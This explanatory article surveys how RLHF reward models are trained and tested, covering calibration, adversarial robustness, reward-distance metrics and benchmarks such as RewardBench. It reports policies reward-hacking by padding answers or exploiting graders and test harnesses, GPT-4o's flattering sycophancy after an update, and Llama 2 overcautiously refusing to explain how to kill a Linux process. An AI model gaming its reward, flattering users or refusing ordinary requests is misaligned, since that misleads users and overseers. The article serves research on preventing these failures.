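# Testing reward models for consistency, adversarial robustness and calibration across distributions

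## Reward models and the 2023 call to test them

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use it in training as a stand-in for human judges, who are too expensive to consult on every answer. Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique behind the first version of ChatGPT. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) break the technique into three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, people evaluate a language model's outputs. Developers then fit a reward model that imitates those evaluations. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model, which researchers call the policy, so that its outputs earn higher scores.

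In 2023, engineers mostly had not tested reward models thoroughly, even though whatever a policy learns from human feedback passes through the reward model. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, wrote that researchers should assess reward models for consistency, robustness to adversarial attacks and calibration across distributions, but typically did not.

### From comparisons to a score

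Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response somebody preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes several ways of collecting these labels. Anthropic had workers pick the better of two responses. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had workers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The workers usually follow detailed instructions on which styles or values to favour. Language models now supply some of the labels too. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example that combined human labels for helpfulness with machine labels for harmlessness.

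Whatever the format, developers usually reduce the judgments to "chosen" and "rejected", so ratings of 5 and 2 are recorded the same way as ratings of 4 and 3. Meta used the size of the gap in training for its Llama 2 models, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

Developers normally build a reward model from a language model, which turns its internal state at each position into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). They replace this final stage with a small linear layer, the score head, which converts the internal state at the last token of the response into a single number. They then train the whole model on preference pairs, commonly in one pass through the data because further passes tend to overfit.

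Training needs a rule that connects two scores to one human choice. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that the probability of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the form now in use. With $r_c$ for the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ for the score of the rejected one,

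$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

and the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Take a pair in which the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The difference is 1, the implied probability is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. Had the worker preferred the response that scored 1, the model would have given that choice a probability of only 0.27, and the loss would be about 1.31. The pressure to change the scores is proportional to the probability placed on the outcome that did not happen, so the second pair pulls nearly three times as hard as the first. A chosen response that already leads by 5 points contributes almost nothing. (Both 2023 papers print this loss with the two scores swapped, which would train a model to favour rejected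 responses. The textbook has it the right way round.)

The implied probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 102 and 101 imply the same 0.73 as scores of 2 and 1, so a single score has no fixed meaning. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts, so the scores for one prompt can sit ten points above the scores for another. The implied probability can be checked, however. If the model is right, people should prefer the higher-scoring response in about 73% of all pairs with a one-point gap.

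Some reward models for mathematics and code are designed differently. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Both learn from labels that mark answers or steps as right or wrong, so they do not need pairs of responses to compare.

### Uses of the score, and how it goes wrong

The simplest use is best-of-N, in which developers sample N responses from the policy, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy. Data filtering is similar, except that developers fine-tune a model on the high-scoring responses.

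Reinforcement learning goes further. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely, and it repeats this over many rounds. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drift, so that the policy maximises

$$r(x, y) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting policy})$$

on average, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they began. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there for a practical reason: without it, as Casper and colleagues note, language models in training often end up producing nonsensical text that the reward model scores highly.

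A reward model can also grade a policy trained by other means or against a different reward model. In 2022, Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised a policy against the first and graded the policy with the second. Lambert reports that after roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

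That divergence is a sign of reward hacking, in which the reward model's score rises while real quality stays the same or falls. If the workers who labelled the data tended to pick the longer of two answers because it looked more thorough, a reward model fitted to their choices will score longer answers higher. A policy trained against it can then raise its score by making its answers longer without improving the advice.

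Reward hacking differs from overfitting, though the two are easily confused. An overfitted model scores well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. A policy that has learned to pad its answers scores well on new prompts too, because the measure itself is flawed. New prompts will not expose this flaw unless somebody judges the answers another way.

### Answer checkers and language-model judges

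By 2026, developers have alternatives to learned reward models. In mathematics and coding, they often use a program to check the answer against a known solution instead. Open-ended tasks have no such solution, so recent work has turned to rubrics, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria. A language model judges the response on each one, and the results are combined into a single reward, which depends strongly on the quality of the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training of several production systems, including DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4's developers report using a generative reward model, which gives its verdict as text, for tasks that are hard to verify.

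So the learned evaluator has changed form in many places without disappearing, and whatever replaces a reward model also needs testing. *C2* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, describes the older kind of reward model, which outputs a single number, as sensitive to superficial features and poor at generalising to new domains. It is not settled whether language-model judges do better. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail conventional ones on reward-model tests, but he bases this on work from 2024 and 2025, and the language models available as judges have improved a great deal since. Answer checkers can be exploited too. In *Lecture 9* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert describes policies that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

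### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra's three properties came out of an argument about what they call objective mismatch. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions and then uses those predictions to choose what to do. Engineers train the predictor for accuracy, but they want the system to succeed at its task, and a predictor can be accurate on average while being wrong in exactly the situations the system steers towards.

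In RLHF, developers train the reward model to agree with preference labels, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and evaluate the finished system by other means, such as human votes, academic benchmarks or a language-model judge. Each of these three parts has its own measure, which can improve without the others. Lambert and Calandra argue that the mismatch lies in assuming that these measures move together when nobody has shown that they do.

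They see a problem in the connection between reward model and policy because engineers look for stable training runs in which reward keeps rising, and a reward model that is easy to optimize does not necessarily give scores that track quality. In the connection between reward model and evaluation, reward models agreed with held-out labels at most 60 to 75 per cent of the time, and no one had studied why they fell short. They think the connection between policy and evaluation contributes least to the problem, but that the problem is easiest to see there, by plotting reward against evaluation results during training.

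One could avoid a separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation, a method also published in 2023 that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Lambert and Calandra grant that this ties reward and policy together. However, it leaves the choice of preference data and the final evaluation as problematic as before, and it makes each element harder to study alone.

The paper is a position paper with no experiments, so it does not establish how large the mismatch is. One of its examples also looks weaker now. Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (that is, stop a program), and the paper presents such refusals as a sign of the mismatch. In his later textbook, Lambert writes that it is inaccurate to blame the training method for such failures, and points to the developers' guidelines for curating data and the balance they wanted between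 safety and other abilities. If the developers had asked for extreme caution, the refusals are weak evidence that the objectives were mismatched.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) provides a better illustration. It describes how an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April, made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks likely amplified the shift. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later. The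 update had made the product worse, even though the training signals and most of the measurements used for approval indicated an improvement.

### What the 2023 papers asked for

In model-based reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a true reward that engineers can compare their model's results against. RLHF has no such reference, so Lambert and Calandra put the evaluation of reward models first among their remedies and called it the foundation for solving the mismatch. Their paper mentions consistency, adversarial robustness and calibration across distributions in a single sentence, without definitions or tests. It refers readers to an earlier paper by Lambert, Gilbert and Zick for those.

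In that earlier paper, Lambert and colleagues criticize the usual practice of setting some preference pairs aside and measuring how often the reward model agrees with them. They argue that a single agreement rate is unlikely to reveal conflicts in the data when the labels pool the judgments of many people in many contexts. They propose instead to use responses built so that the better one is known, across categories such as reasoning and factuality. They could cite one existing test of this general kind, a 2023 benchmark by Shen and colleagues that checks whether a reward model's scores stay the same when a text is reworded without changing its meaning.

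The other proposals borrow from red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Testers would search for strings that receive unexpectedly high or low scores, since a policy in training might find and exploit the same strings. They would also compare the scores of potentially harmful texts with those of neutral ones. Both tests are easier to run than red-teaming a chatbot, because the output is a number and nobody has to interpret a reply. But they require access to the reward model. Outsiders can attack a closed chatbot through its public interface and publish what they find, but they can't do the same with a private reward model, even though it may be used to train the next system.

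None of these proposals tests calibration. Lambert and Calandra mention calibrated probability estimates elsewhere, as a technique that reward-model training might borrow from older work. But neither paper explains how to measure whether responses given a 73% chance of being preferred are preferred about 73% of the time, or whether this still holds on prompts unlike those in training.

Lambert and Calandra also argued for evaluating reward models as "an indirect but useful path" to measuring the preference datasets used for open RLHF models. Such datasets were few and expensive to make, and nobody could say with confidence why some worked better than others. The paper predicts that evaluating reward models would help measure these datasets, but offers no evidence. That would work only if differences between datasets show up in the reward models trained on them, and if testers can separate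 those differences from the effects of everything else that goes into a reward model, starting with the language model it is built on.

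## What it takes to approximate a reward function

Lambert and Calandra wanted researchers to check whether a reward model is a "reasonable approximation of a reward function". A reward model might rank responses correctly but misjudge how much better one is than another. It might also score nearly every response in a test set correctly but be badly wrong about one that the policy later learns to produce. How much each error matters depends on how developers use the scores.

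A small example makes the differences easy to calculate. Suppose a policy can give five responses to a medical question. Responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Response E, a fluent answer that recommends a dangerous dose, has a true reward of −5. The policy writes A, B, C and D equally often, and E once in a thousand attempts. Nobody has such numbers for real responses, so the example assumes them. It also assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so about 73% of them prefer A to B.

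### What comparisons cannot determine

Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, any amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$ cancels:

$$\sigma\big((r_c + f(x)) - (r_r + f(x))\big) = \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

More data would not reveal $f(x)$, since adding it to the reward does not change the predicted choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function partially identifiable when several versions of it fit unlimited data equally well. Preference pairs never compare answers to different prompts. The paper's results imply that if labellers also made these comparisons, they would remove most of the ambiguity and leave only one constant, shared by all prompts.

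Preference pairs carry information about the gaps between responses only because people disagree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 73% of people prefer A to B, the gap in reward must be about 1. If everyone preferred A, any positive gap would fit, and training would keep widening it because a wider gap always lowers the loss. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this: comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise determine the size of the differences in reward, while error-free comparisons determine only the order. The proof assumes unlimited data, with each pair compared many times, and labellers whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If people are split over A and B because some care about tone and others about accuracy, the fitted gap will reflect that split as well as any difference in quality.

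Some reward models represent disagreement by predicting a spread as well as a score. Comparisons alone do not determine both quantities, so *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds two coarse "anchor" labels to the training data, which make such models identifiable.

### Changes that leave the best policy unchanged

The missing constant is harmless in most uses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method of that name, gives the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty for drift:

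$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding a constant $f(x)$ to every reward for a prompt multiplies both the terms and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the policy stays the same. Best-of-N is also unaffected, because it only compares responses to one prompt. The constant does matter if developers filter training data by keeping every response above a single cut-off, because it then favors some prompts arbitrarily. The paper also notes that policy training can become unstable unless the algorithm subtracts a baseline from the rewards.

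Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't affect best-of-N, but in the formula above it has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that number. If the four ordinary responses are equally likely at the start and $\beta = 1$, the true rewards raise A's share from 25% to 64%, while rewards one hundredth as large raise it to only 25.4%. Developers could recover the 64% by lowering $\beta$ to 0.01, provided they knew that the scores were a hundred times too small.

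An uneven change that keeps the order can do more damage. Suppose a reward model scores the four responses 3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Best-of-N still picks the same response every time. But a policy that always writes B now scores 0.2, while one that writes A half the time and D the other half averages 1.5. By the true rewards, the first policy is better, at 2 against 1.5. Such comparisons arise in training because a policy is always a mixture of responses, and because one network serves many prompts and may improve on some while getting worse on others.

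### Three flawed reward models

The same five responses can show why researchers need more than one test. The "shrunken" model below divides every true reward by 100. The "blind-spot" model gives the true reward for every response except E. The "constant" model gives every response the same score.

| Response | Share of policy's output | True reward | Shrunken model | Blind-spot model | Constant model |
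|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | just under 25% | 3 | 0.03 | 3 | 1 |
| B | just under 25% | 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 1 |
| C | just under 25% | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| D | just under 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0.1% | −5 | −0.05 | 9 | 1 |

The shrunken model has perfect pairwise accuracy, and no search will find a bad response that it ranks above a good one. But the differences between its rewards are too small, so it implies that 50.7% of people prefer A to D, when 95% do. A calibration test would reveal this error, which an accuracy test cannot detect.

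On the four common responses, the blind-spot model gets the order and the gaps right, so it passes tests of accuracy and calibration. Only about one in 375 pairs of different responses drawn from the policy contains E, so testers are unlikely to notice that the model lacks adversarial robustness unless they look for responses with undeservedly high scores.

A constant model, which gives every response the same score, is useless as a reward model because it is insensitive to quality. Best-of-N would choose at random, and reinforcement learning would have no signal to learn from. Yet the model is perfectly invariant to rewording, and an attacker cannot raise its scores. It also implies a 50% chance for every preference, which is perfectly calibrated if testers shuffle each pair so that people prefer the first response half the time. Testers can detect the problem immediately by measuring accuracy.

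Even two tests are not enough. The blind-spot model would pass tests of accuracy and calibration, the shrunken model would pass accuracy and adversarial search, and the constant model would pass calibration and adversarial search. All three would pass an invariance test.

### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow. The proof depends on reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to responses sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such responses. The variance over A to D is 1.25 for the true rewards and 0.000125 for the shrunken model.

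The proof starts from how policy-gradient algorithms, the usual kind in RLHF, work. They make responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. In the simplest case the policy has one adjustable number for each response, and the push on that number is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $\bar r$ the average score. If all the likely responses score about the same, the bracket is close to zero for each of them. An unlikely response might have a large bracket, but its small probability cancels the effect. The push on A is 0.375 under the true rewards and 0.00375 under the shrunken model. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues show that the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the cube root of the variance.

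A weak push at the start could still grow quickly. They rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient. The time needed to raise the average reward by any fixed amount is therefore at least on the order of

$$\big(\text{average initial reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

This holds whether progress is measured by the reward model's scores or by the true reward. Accuracy does not prevent it, because scores can be squeezed arbitrarily close together without changing their order.

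The result also shows that an inaccurate reward model can train a policy quickly. Suppose a reward model scores A at 3 but reverses the rest, with D at 2, C at 1 and B at 0. It orders three of the six pairs correctly, no better than chance. Yet at the start of training, the average true reward rises 20 times as fast as under the shrunken model, and the policy eventually settles on A. In the theorem, the time required is at most proportional to one over the starting probability of some sufficiently good response, even though the reward model misorders almost every pair that excludes that response.

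The half of the theorem about slow training covers ordinary language models. For the half that compares reward models, Razin and colleagues had to assume a policy with a separate parameter for every possible response and a small enough penalty for drift. Both halves assume exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training, so the theorem does not show that accuracy is harmful.

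Multiplying the shrunken model's scores by 100 would repair it. Razin and colleagues accept that scale alone is unimportant, and they put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The harder case is a reward model whose scores range widely, but mostly over responses that the policy almost never writes. If it scores gibberish at −100 and the four ordinary responses between 0 and 0.03, its overall range is large, and rescaling by that range won't separate the ordinary responses.

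Their experiments suggest that this happens with real reward models. They used an existing reward model as the true reward, relabelled a public preference dataset with it, and trained five new reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from elsewhere. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. Then they used each model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The sixth model ranked every pair correctly, but it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate models, whose accuracy on the policy's own responses was 59 to 66 per cent. Early in training, policies trained with some of the new reward models even scored higher on the true reward than a policy trained on it directly.

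After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation is weak evidence that accuracy hurts, because it comes from only a handful of reward models, including one that the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to raise true reward. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The advantage of the fast, inaccurate reward models was temporary. With longer training, the true reward they produced levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking.

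Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly identical scores to another's. Razin and colleagues prove that the better reward model for training can therefore differ between two policies that start out equally good. When they trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model changed from policy to policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

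Best-of-N does not have this problem because it uses no gradient. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. Developers of training methods have also started to use reward variance to choose prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop prompts on which the policy nearly always succeeds or fails, or that sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance, and extends the idea to rubric-based rewards.

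### Why a small average error can hide a large loss

The blind-spot model has the opposite trouble, since training on it works too well. With best-of-N, its effect depends on how many responses developers sample:

| Responses sampled (N) | Chance that E is among them | Average score from the blind-spot model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.51 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2.64 | 2.59 |
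| 16 | 1.6% | 3.09 | 2.86 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.57 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.79 | −2.06 |

Up to 16 samples, the reward model does what developers want. At 1,000 samples, the batch usually includes E, which wins whenever it is present. The score keeps rising as the number of samples grows, so developers who watched only the score would conclude that more sampling was better.

The blind-spot model's average error on the policy's own responses is just 0.014 points, because it is wrong by 14 points on only one response in a thousand. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring differences between reward functions, makes the general point that testing a reward model on a set of examples can only show that it is accurate on that distribution. Optimising a policy against the reward model necessarily changes the distribution of responses.

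One can work out when a small average error does guarantee a small loss. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error over a test distribution in which response $y$ has probability $D(y)$. The error on any single response is then at most $\varepsilon / D(y)$. Suppose developers pick the response $\hat y$ with the highest score, while the truly best response is $y^*$. What they lose by this choice, which researchers call regret, satisfies

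$$r(y^*) - r(\hat y) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{D(y^*)} + \frac{\varepsilon}{D(\hat y)}$$

because $\hat y$ can only win if the reward model underrates $y^*$, overrates $\hat y$, or both. So the guarantee is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the probability of the rarest response that might win. To rule out a victory for E, testers would have to show an average error below about 0.008. If E came up once in a billion attempts, they would need an error below 0.000000008.

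With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are far too improbable for any test set to cover. A low average error is therefore compatible with the largest possible loss, unless something else limits where the reward model can be wrong.

The penalty for drift helps only partly. By the formula for the best penalised policy, optimising against the blind-spot model with $\beta = 1$ raises E's share from 0.1% to 51%, and the average true reward falls to −1.3. With $\beta = 3$, E's share is only 1.1%, but the stronger penalty also limits how much the policy improves. Its average true reward reaches 1.8, while the best response is worth 3.

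A high enough score can also make a very rare response common under the policy. A response's boost is exponential in its score, so at $\beta = 1$ a response that is a million times rarer than another needs a score only about 14 points higher to reach the same share of the policy's output. If E came up once in a billion attempts, a score of 23 would give it half the output, and the average error on the test distribution would be about 0.00000003. The penalty gives a firm guarantee only when the scores have a limited range and $\beta$ is large relative to that range.

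### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning met these problems before language models became the main application. They usually checked a learned reward by training a policy on it and observing how the policy behaved. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object that this takes a lot of computation and that a bad outcome might come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. A good outcome can also mislead. If a learned reward correctly ranks A first but wrongly ranks D second, a policy trained on it will still write A, and the mistake stays hidden until A is unavailable.

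They propose to compare two reward functions directly with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which runs from 0 to 1. It first removes "potential shaping". This is a kind of bonus that an agent receives for entering a state and pays back on leaving, so that it cannot affect which policy is best. In RLHF the policy gives one response, receives one reward and stops. The only shaping left in that case is a constant for each prompt, the same constant that comparisons cannot determine. EPIC then measures the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of cases, the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

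$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

Because a correlation ignores scale, two rewards that differ only by a positive factor are at distance 0.

In return, EPIC limits how much one can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The regret, under the true reward $R_A$, of using the best policy for the learned reward $R_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

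where $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward and $\gamma$, which is below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The constant $K$ depends on coverage. Multiplying the coverage distribution by $K$ must give every case at least the probability that either optimal policy gives it. The best policy for the blind-spot model always writes E. If the coverage distribution contains E once in a thousand cases, $K$ must be at least 1,000.

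The distance between the true reward and the blind-spot model also depends on which cases are covered. If the cases include only A to D, the distance is 0 and the model looks perfect. If they follow the distribution of the policy's own output, it is 0.19 and the model looks fairly good. If all five responses count equally, it is 0.94 and the model looks almost exactly backwards.

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's guarantee is the wrong one because it limits regret relative to the overall size of the reward, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies barely differ. They introduce a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which take the environment into account. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the difference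 between the best and worst policies. A small distance therefore means a small worst-case loss, while a large distance means that some policy change that looks like an improvement would do real harm.

Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can give the second guarantee in every environment, since in some environments the agent's actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment in advance. In 49,152 comparisons between random rewards in small artificial environments, one STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. With equal weight on all five responses, the blind-spot model's STARC distance from the true reward is 1.88 by the same measure, out of a maximum of 2.

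EPIC and STARC both assign the shrunken model a distance of 0. They are designed to measure where optimisation could end up, and they don't measure how long it takes to get there. They also don't account for scale, which matters when developers fix the penalty for drift in advance.

A more basic obstacle for language models is that both distances require a true reward to compare against. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends the distances when a dataset of true rewards exists. Researchers can meet this condition by supplying the true reward themselves. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a known toxicity classifier to train small language models to avoid toxic text, then tried to reconstruct the reward from the models' behaviour. The reconstructed rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84 to 89 per cent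 accuracy. However, detecting toxicity is a narrow task, and no classifier supplies a true reward for general helpfulness.

Testers must also choose a coverage distribution. If it gives every string of tokens the same weight, nearly all the text it produces is gibberish. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for a similar problem outside language, because EPIC evaluates learned rewards on cases unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate. If testers sample from the policy instead, they get sensible text but will probably miss responses like E, and $K$ becomes enormous.

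Sampling also adds noise. Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances for a simulated robot arm whose state consists of only 11 numbers. The estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimates still ordered the reward functions correctly, so they could be used to rank candidates, but they were too inaccurate to provide a regret guarantee.

Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to proceed without the true reward. One is to obtain a very good substitute once and measure everything else against it. If the substitute is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, a reward model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the substitute plus $\varepsilon$. The other is to compare many learned rewards with each other and place more trust in large clusters, since several methods produced similar rewards. But clusters are weak evidence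 for language reward models, because a bias shared by all their training data, such as a preference for longer answers, will give them the same errors.

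## Why agreement with held-out labels became the usual test

Developers mostly relied on pairwise accuracy on preference pairs held out from training, even though the blind-spot and shrunken models would both pass this test. Explanations for why developers measured little else come mostly from researchers' own accounts of the field, so they are worth checking against what happened when circumstances changed.

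### Why developers measured little else

For a long time, outsiders had almost no reward models to test. Lambert and colleagues wrote in 2023 that developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously. Then Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), which announced a public leaderboard for reward models, covered more than 30 of them that March. The paper behind the leaderboard, also called *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), reported results for more than 80. But researchers with access still scored the models by accuracy. Lack of access also can't explain why developers did so little rigorous testing, since they could test their own models however they liked.

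Developers tended to judge a reward model by the policy trained with it. Lambert and colleagues wrote that a reward model is "deemed good when it is good for the downstream task". Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, agree that this is the ultimate test, because in principle only the trained policy matters. But the test's cost limits how often anyone can run it, and Gleave and colleagues had already objected to that cost. Frick and colleagues could afford to test only nine reward models this way. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, avoided reinforcement learning because it is slow and unstable.

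Held-out accuracy takes very little work to measure compared with the other properties, because the labels already exist and the reward model only has to score each response once. To test consistency, researchers need edited versions of the responses, and someone has to check that each edit leaves the quality unchanged or changes it as intended. To test adversarial robustness, they have to search for responses with suspiciously high scores and then judge whether those responses are actually bad. Testing calibration across distributions requires new labels for every distribution.

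Developers probably neglected calibration on the original distribution because they had no direct use for the probabilities. Reinforcement learning uses the raw scores, as Lambert and Calandra note, and best-of-N uses only their order. Cost does not explain the neglect, because developers could have checked calibration with the same held-out pairs, by grouping the reward model's predictions by implied probability and counting how often the labels agreed in each group.

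Different reward models also score on different scales. Lambert and Calandra quote a 2012 paper that recommends learning from comparisons where "absolute rewards have no natural scale". When Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues plotted the scores of public reward models, few of the distributions were bell-shaped and even fewer were centred on zero. They left open which distribution would suit reinforcement learning best. Accuracy avoids the problem of scale because it depends only on which response scores higher, so it can even be used to compare a conventional reward model with a chatbot that just names the better response. The differences in scale are a good reason not to compare raw scores, but calibration is still worth testing because the difference between two scores has a definite meaning under the Bradley–Terry model.

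*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points to the field's isolation from research on automatic quality metrics. Machine translation researchers have tested such metrics in yearly contests since 2007, checking both individual judgments and overall rankings. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, Gehrmann found that fewer than 10% of citations crossed between research on metrics and research on reward models. Useful tools may have gone unnoticed as a result. A small translation metric from 2022 chose the better English-to-Chinese translation in 86% of hard pairs, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, although it did much worse than GPT-4o from Chinese to English. But citation counts cannot show that isolation caused the neglect, and Gehrmann acknowledges that translation metrics are often poorly calibrated too. Cost and the habit of judging the policy are better explanations,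 because both persisted after reward models became public.

### What 60 to 75 per cent agreement means

The 60 to 75 per cent range for agreement between reward models and people comes from three papers that OpenAI and Anthropic researchers published between 2020 and 2022. One of them is the InstructGPT paper, which Gehrmann says contains no evaluation of its reward model. That claim seems too strong if the paper reports an agreement rate.

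People disagree about which response is better, so no reward model could match every label, and a score of 70% is better than it sounds next to the 50% that guessing would give. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy on older test sets at 60 to 70%. Zhou and colleagues write that human labellers typically agree with each other at most 70 to 80% of the time. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because the first is a limit on a reward model's accuracy and the second is a rate of agreement between people.

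Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the more popular response in a pair. A reward model can do no better than choose that response, which matches a randomly chosen person's label with probability $p$. Two randomly chosen people agree with each other with probability

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If every pair splits people 82 to 18, they agree 70% of the time, and the best possible reward model scores 82%. Now suppose that everyone agrees about 40% of the pairs and people are evenly split over the rest. They still agree 70% of the time, but no reward model can score above 70%. In general, when people agree at an average rate $a$, the ceiling lies in the range

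$$a \;\le\; \text{highest possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

With 80% agreement, it lies between 80% and 89%.

A reward model with a held-out accuracy of 70% could therefore be as good as the labels allow or 12 points below that limit, even if developers know that people agree 70% of the time. If each pair has only one label, developers don't know the agreement rate either. Collecting several labels for each pair would show which is true for a given dataset. In 2023, Lambert and Calandra called it essential to find the true upper bounds for different types of preference data.

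Later results suggest that noisy labels account for much of the shortfall. Frick and colleagues tested reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. The strongest reward model they tested agreed with 66.6% of the votes, and a group of leading language models judging together agreed with 68.6%. These were much more capable evaluators than the reward models of 2022, but they agreed with individual people about as often.

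### How the main benchmarks build their test items

Newer preference datasets such as UltraFeedback and Nectar came without test sets, so developers who trained on them used test pairs from older projects. RewardBench offered a common alternative. Like the tests Lambert and colleagues proposed in 2023, it uses pairs in which the better response is known, so a good reward model should get all of them right.

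The benchmark has 2,985 prompts in four categories. The chat category mostly pairs a strong language model's response with a weaker one's. The hard chat category includes answers that read well but address a slightly different question. In the safety category, a refusal should score higher than a harmful answer, but a helpful answer should score higher than a refusal if the prompt is harmless but contains an alarming word. The reasoning category pairs correct code with buggy code, and reference solutions to mathematics problems with a language model's wrong answers.

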